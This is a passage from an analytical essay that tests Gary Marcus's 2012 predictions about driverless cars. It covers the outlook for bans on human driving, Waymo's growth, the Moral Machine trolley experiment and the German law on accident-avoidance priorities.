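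Market Street in San Francisco looks like an exception. The city closed much of it to private cars, and since 26 August 2025 has let Waymo pick up passengers there. According to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*, Waymo could at first operate from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. and from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m. Uber and Lyft's luxury services, which have human drivers, could operate only during the second period, so for seven hours a day Waymo could pick up passengers there when they could not.

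But the rule depends on who owns the vehicle, and it never excluded human drivers as such. The restrictions approved in 2019 cover private vehicles and leave the whole street open to commercial ones, according to slides from the city's transport agency, SFMTA (2025). Waymo's cars are commercially owned, so they were never covered, and the company had been staying away as something of a courtesy, according to Streetsblog (2025). Waymo has shown little interest in the street since. In April 2026 a city planner said that Waymo was not picking anyone up on Market Street, while Uber's human drivers were, according to SFGate's *Illegal cars on Market Street surge after Mayor Lurie welcomes Waymo* (2026).

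Other proposals would restrict driverless cars or protect human drivers. Minneapolis considered requiring a paid "safety monitor" in every driverless taxi, according to Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026). The council passed a version of the rule, but the mayor vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed 7–5 in October, CBS News reported. Supporters plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). California's freeway order against Waymo also restricts driverless cars.

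In Texas, some legislators want to rule out a human driving ban in advance. In *H.J.R. No. 106*, state representative Schaefer (2023) proposed a constitutional right to travel in a vehicle "using human decision-making", after making a similar proposal in 2021. The 2023 version died after going to committee. It had a possible loophole, because laws that carry a criminal penalty could have limited the right. It would also have voided any law whose purpose was to abridge the right, but a legislature could have said that its purpose was safety. In 2025, Schatzline's *H.B. No. 1074* went further by protecting human driving against any law that required automation, though only in cars with a combustion engine.

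A federal rule change allowing driverless cars without steering wheels might reduce human driving without forbidding it, because nobody could drive those cars but people could keep driving the ones they already had. The head of NHTSA said in July 2026 that the agency would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering wheel requirement for driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

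### How far there is to go

A general ban would be unworkable until driverless cars could replace most human driving, and in 2026 they account for almost none of the miles driven. Waymo's total mileage without a human driver rose by 144 million between the figure Zipper reported in January and the end of June, which suggests a pace of between 200 and 300 million miles a year. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so even at the higher pace, Waymo accounts for about one mile in 10,000.

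Rapid growth could change this within Marcus's window. Waymo's mileage would have to double between 12 and 13 times to reach half of all American driving. If it doubled every year, that would happen in about 2039. At 50% growth a year, still very fast for a business that has to build and maintain cars, it would take until the late 2040s. Other companies' cars would bring the date forward, but the hardest places for driverless cars, such as those with heavy snow, would probably come last.

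People also keep their cars for a long time. The average car or light truck on American roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to the research firm S&P Global Mobility. If the country ended sales of human-driven cars in 2035, as Bhargava and Berkey might want if their conditions were met by then, many would still be running in 2042. To take them off the road sooner, the government would have to compensate millions of owners or leave them without a car.

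Voters would also have to accept a ban. *A Future Without Human Driving* (2020), a law review article, cites a 2018 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which 71% of people said they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The article predicts that such fears will slow adoption until confidence grows, as happened with lifts without attendants. That may well be right, but a politician could hardly propose a ban before then.

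### Other forecasts of a ban

Others have made similar forecasts since Marcus. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in March 2015 that people might one day outlaw driving because it was too dangerous, but he gave no date. In January 2016 the *Mother Jones* blogger Kevin Drum guessed that real driverless cars would arrive in seven or eight years, and that human driving would be broadly illegal ten years after they became widely available. Since 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been estimating when at least two US states will first disallow human-driven vehicles on public roads (*When will at least two US states first disallow human-driven vehicles*, 2021).

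| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2012 | The law may forbid you to drive your own car | Within two or three decades (2032 to 2042) |
| Musk, 2015 | People may outlaw driving | None given |
| Drum, 2016 | Driving is broadly illegal on streets without a special licence, with differences between states | About 2033 or 2034 |
| Brooks, 2018 | One major city bans parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 |
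| Brooks, 2018 | Most US cities have such rules in most of their downtown | 2045 at the earliest |
| Metaculus users, as of November 2025 | Two US states disallow human-driven vehicles | Median November 2070 |

Drum's forecast is the closest to Marcus's in scope and the boldest on timing. He was nearly right about when driverless taxis would arrive, but they are still not widely available, so the ten years he allowed before a ban have arguably not begun. If that period began in 2030, he would expect a ban in about 2040, still within Marcus's window.

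Brooks's first event is by far the easiest to bring about, since one city council could do it for a few downtown streets. He reasoned that driverless cars could coordinate with one another if no people were driving among them. In 2026 he said his expectation that the event would happen in time was "in grave danger" and called himself overly optimistic.

The Metaculus figure comes from a summary beside a related question, Pshyeah's *When will a DUI be overruled or turned down* (2019). The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2054 to 2095, so users gave a two-state ban less than a one in four chance even by 2054, twelve years after Marcus's later date. An older version had a median of December 2072 and a 19% chance of no such ban before the end of 2119. Only 53 people had contributed, one more than in the older version, so the estimate may reflect little new thinking about Waymo's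 recent growth. A two-state ban is also a demanding test, since a ban in a single state, or in a country other than the United States, could make Marcus right about "you" for millions of people.

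## Whether driverless cars need an ethical system

Marcus's last claim was that once machines drive far better than people, they will need ethical systems. He was partly right, but any driverless car needs rules about whom it may put at risk, however well or badly it drives. Germany has required some such rules by law since 2021. They are much simpler than the moral reasoning Marcus had in mind, and nothing in Waymo's record suggests that its cars need more.

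### Marcus's argument

In the essay's example, your car is crossing a bridge at 50 miles per hour when a school bus carrying forty children strays into its path. The car can swerve, which might kill you, or keep going, which puts all the children at risk. There is no time to ask you, so the computer must decide.

Marcus thought the problem might be even more pressing in war. Robot soldiers would not panic or take revenge, but they would also have no compassion. Human Rights Watch had just called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Marcus dismissed this as unrealistic because the Pentagon had invested too much in them and few parents would send a child to fight if a robot could go instead. The parallel with cars is loose, because choosing whom to harm is part of an autonomous weapon's normal work, whereas a car faces that choice only when something has gone wrong.

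Discussions of robot ethics often begin with the three laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Marcus objected that nobody knew how to program an idea as abstract as harm. He also thought the laws were too restrictive, since they would stop a robot from shooting a hostage-taker. Finally, he thought they might be unfair to robots, because a self-aware machine that had to obey them would be a kind of slave.

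Only the first objection matters much for cars, and it has weakened. A language model in 2026 can explain what counts as harm in most everyday situations, but a car has to recognise harm from sensor data in a fraction of a second. A more basic problem, illustrated by the bridge example, is that the first law doesn't determine what to do when every available action may hurt someone.

Marcus argued that simpler goals also fail. A computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip, and a car programmed to minimise harm would never leave the driveway. He also worried that human ethics was unfinished, since earlier generations had accepted slavery, and he hoped that machines would eventually make moral progress beyond ours. That hope suits cars poorly, because other people on the road need to predict what a car will do, and a regulator can hardly approve one whose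 principles might change after the inspection.

### The paper behind the essay

Marcus compared these failures to a genie that grants what people ask for instead of what they want. He linked to a paper from the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent machines. *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the link, which leads to a file called SaME.pdf. The file name matches the initials of Muehlhauser and Helm's *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2011), which became the book chapter *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

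Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles you give it. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever. A similarly powerful machine told to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. The danger comes from combining enormous power with a literal reading of instructions. They recommend looking instead to theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions, roughly if they were better informed and thought more clearly.

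A driverless car follows its instructions literally, but it can only steer, brake and accelerate, so it can't remake the world to achieve a badly specified goal. Its literalness can still hurt people. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a routine for pulling over after a collision. The routine would have been sensible if she had not been underneath the car, but the software had misread the collision, and a better moral theory would not have corrected that error.

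The car that never leaves the driveway has a different fault, because its goal doesn't include taking anyone anywhere. Engineers can easily add the journey to the goal, but they then have to decide how much risk a quicker journey is worth. That decision is a moral judgement, even if they don't call it one.

### How often the choice would arise

The better reflexes that Marcus expected of machines also make his dilemma rarer. A car moving at speed *v* travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before stopping, where *t* is the delay before it brakes and *a* is how hard it brakes. From 50 miles per hour on a dry road, hard braking takes about 105 feet. A person who reacts in a second and a half travels another 110 feet before braking, while a computer that reacts in a quarter of a second travels another 18.

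If the bus appears 150 feet ahead, a computer-driven car stops with more than 25 feet to spare, while a human driver hits the bus at about 39 miles per hour. If it appears 75 feet ahead, both hit it, the computer-driven car at about 34 miles per hour and the human driver before touching the brake. Marcus considered only swerving or keeping going, but in most versions of his example the car should brake as hard as it can, which helps everyone.

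His example has another weakness. A loaded school bus weighs several times as much as a car, so the person in the car is probably in the most danger unless the impact pushes the bus off the bridge. Rough Type's *Moral code*, a blog post responding to the essay, replaced the bus with three children who fall into the road from the walkway. This is a much better dilemma because pedestrians have no protection.

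Even a rare dilemma would come up somewhere if driverless cars did all the driving. At the current American mileage, a dilemma that arises once in a billion miles would arise about 3,000 times a year. Programmers would also have settled the car's response in advance. Their company would have had years to think about it, so it could not plead lack of time, as a driver who makes a bad choice in half a second can.

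### The Moral Machine experiment

The bridge example is a trolley case, a dilemma in which harm is unavoidable and someone must choose who suffers it. *Can machines be programmed to make moral judgments?* (2012), a blog post from the same week as the essay, compared the example with psychologists' experiments on runaway trolleys. The largest such experiment, conducted a few years later, was about driverless cars.

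*The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, describes a website they launched in June 2016. The site showed visitors a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups, typically because its brakes had failed, and asked whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 kinds of character, including babies, doctors, criminals and dogs. The dilemmas came in sets of 13 and varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages and number, whether they were in the car, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

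The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so people chose the young roughly three times in four. People also slightly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers. If those preferences carry over to Marcus's bridge example, most people would want the car to swerve, because the children are young, there are many of them, and they are not in the car.

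Countries fell into three groups. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in one group, mostly Asian and Middle Eastern, and stronger in another, largely Latin American. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Differences between individuals were small by comparison. For instance, men and women leaned the same way on every factor.

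Awad and colleagues don't think governments should simply adopt the results. The participants were self-selected and probably younger and keener on technology than the public. The scenarios also told them exactly who would die. A real car would have to estimate whether a shape was a child and whether a collision would be fatal, so answers that depend on the victim's age would be of little use to it.

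The answers also depend on who is in the car. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. They ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in 2015, according to *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper. This conflict is less of a problem for driverless taxis because they often drive without passengers, and an empty taxi that must hit either a wall or a child should hit the wall.

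### Whether trolley cases describe driving

Rodney Brooks thinks the discussion is a waste of time. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, he asks readers how often they have had to decide which group of people to drive into. He answers that neither they nor anyone they know ever has, so he sees no reason to expect driverless cars to face that decision. He adds that cars can't tell nuns from robbers, and that the real work is making them recognise unusual situations.

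His question is good, but it may miss some cases. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die in crashes can't report a dilemma, and that survivors may not have realised they were in one. More importantly, they add that a car divides risk among people even when nobody is certain to get hurt.

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. Passing close gives the cyclist a four-in-a-million chance of serious injury and the oncoming driver a one-in-a-million chance, while passing wide gives each of them a three-in-a-million chance. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Software that minimises total risk will pass close, since the risks add up to five in a million rather than six, but software that protects whoever is most at risk will pass wide, since that lowers the highest individual risk from four in a million to three. The car could also wait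 behind the cyclist, which is safer for the cyclist and the oncoming driver but slower for its passenger.

Driverless cars constantly make choices like this, and somebody has to decide how they should make them. Two Carnegie Mellon philosophers made the same point in a letter published in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Driverless Cars Think* (2018). They wrote that developers must choose what counts as successful driving, and that no choice is uniquely right. That holds even when the software learns from examples, because somebody still chooses the examples and decides which results to reward.

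But a car that follows a sensible policy for passing cyclists doesn't have to reason about ethics, any more than a lift does to stay still while its doors are open. People do the reasoning beforehand, and much of it is already in traffic law, for instance in rules that set a minimum distance for passing a cyclist. The attentive driver that Waymo models in its tests is a standard of skill, close to what a court would expect of a person. Waymo's cars have fallen short for mundane reasons, as with the stopped school buses, and a car can learn to stop for a school bus without any theory of whose life matters more.

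### Who decides

In 2012 the journalist John Pavlus replied to Marcus that the real problems would be practical ones of product and interface design. He expected designers, lawyers and consumers, rather than philosophers, to settle what counted as a moral machine, according to the passage quoted in Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction*. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari later joked that Toyota would sell two models, the Altruist and the Egoist, and let customers choose. The Egoist would sell better if Bonnefon's participants answered sincerely.

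A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics considers a car that must either hit a child at the mouth of a tunnel or crash and kill its passenger. Some people think a driver would be wrong to hit the child, but hardly anyone thinks she would be wrong to sacrifice herself. Crashing is therefore the morally safer choice, and the post concludes that, other things equal, driverless cars should crash too. The step from human drivers to driverless cars is doubtful, because a driver who sacrifices herself has chosen to do so, while a company that programs the car to crash makes that choice for the passenger.

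Carmakers have said little that is specific. Christoph von Hugo, who managed driverless car safety at Mercedes, told an interviewer that the car should "save the one in the car", a remark that Broussard (2019), in *The trolley problem*, quotes as an example of engineers' poor training in ethics. His reasoning was less crude than the quotation suggests, because he was talking about a case in which the car can be sure of saving only its passenger, and in a real emergency it would often have less information about everyone else. Still, a remark in an interview gives little idea of how any car's software works.

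### What German law requires

Germany has legislated on the matter instead of leaving it to carmakers. In 2017 an official ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving, including a ban on choosing between people by personal features such as age. The ban conflicts with people's preference for saving the young, as found by the Moral Machine. In 2021 parliament added a similar ban to the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), which still carries its original date.

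Section 1e of the act requires a driverless car to have an accident avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

On Marcus's bridge, a German car could not use the children's age as a reason to favour them. It is less clear whether it could favour them because there were forty of them. The act doesn't mention numbers, and the commission had left open whether a car might sacrifice a few people to save many. The commission did say that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, but this would not settle the matter, since the children are also in a vehicle.

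The caution has roots in German constitutional law. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by Algorithm?") that the law forbids treating a person as a mere object and holds all people to be of equal worth. Letting software decide who lives could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more.

The act also comes close to Asimov's first two laws. A human supervisor can order a manoeuvre remotely, but the car must check it and stop somewhere safe instead if it would endanger anyone. Marcus thought nobody could program such laws because harm was too abstract. The German rule is easier to program because it covers only danger on the road.

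If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop, suggest a way forward and let the supervisor decide. In the United States, Waymo's remote staff can similarly tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, according to Brooks. The software therefore needs its own priorities only when there is no time for a person to make the difficult judgement.

Marcus's claim has already come true in Germany, on the loosest reading of "ethical systems". But the requirement applies to every driverless car there, including any that drive no better than a person. Lawmakers needed such rules because they were letting cars with no driver make the decision. A driverless car that crashed often would need them even more than a safe one.

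Brooks predicted in 2018 that before 2050 no car would be in an accident where its solution to a trolley case was "practically invoked", and in the summer of 2026 he still listed the forecast as open. Whether it holds depends largely on what counts as a solution. If a driverless car in Germany hits a parked van to avoid a pedestrian, it applies the act's priority for human life, though most people would just call that good driving. A choice between two lives would be a clearer test. The act requires the car's keeper to store data from crashes, near misses and unplanned swerves, so there should be a record if such a choice ever arises on a German road.
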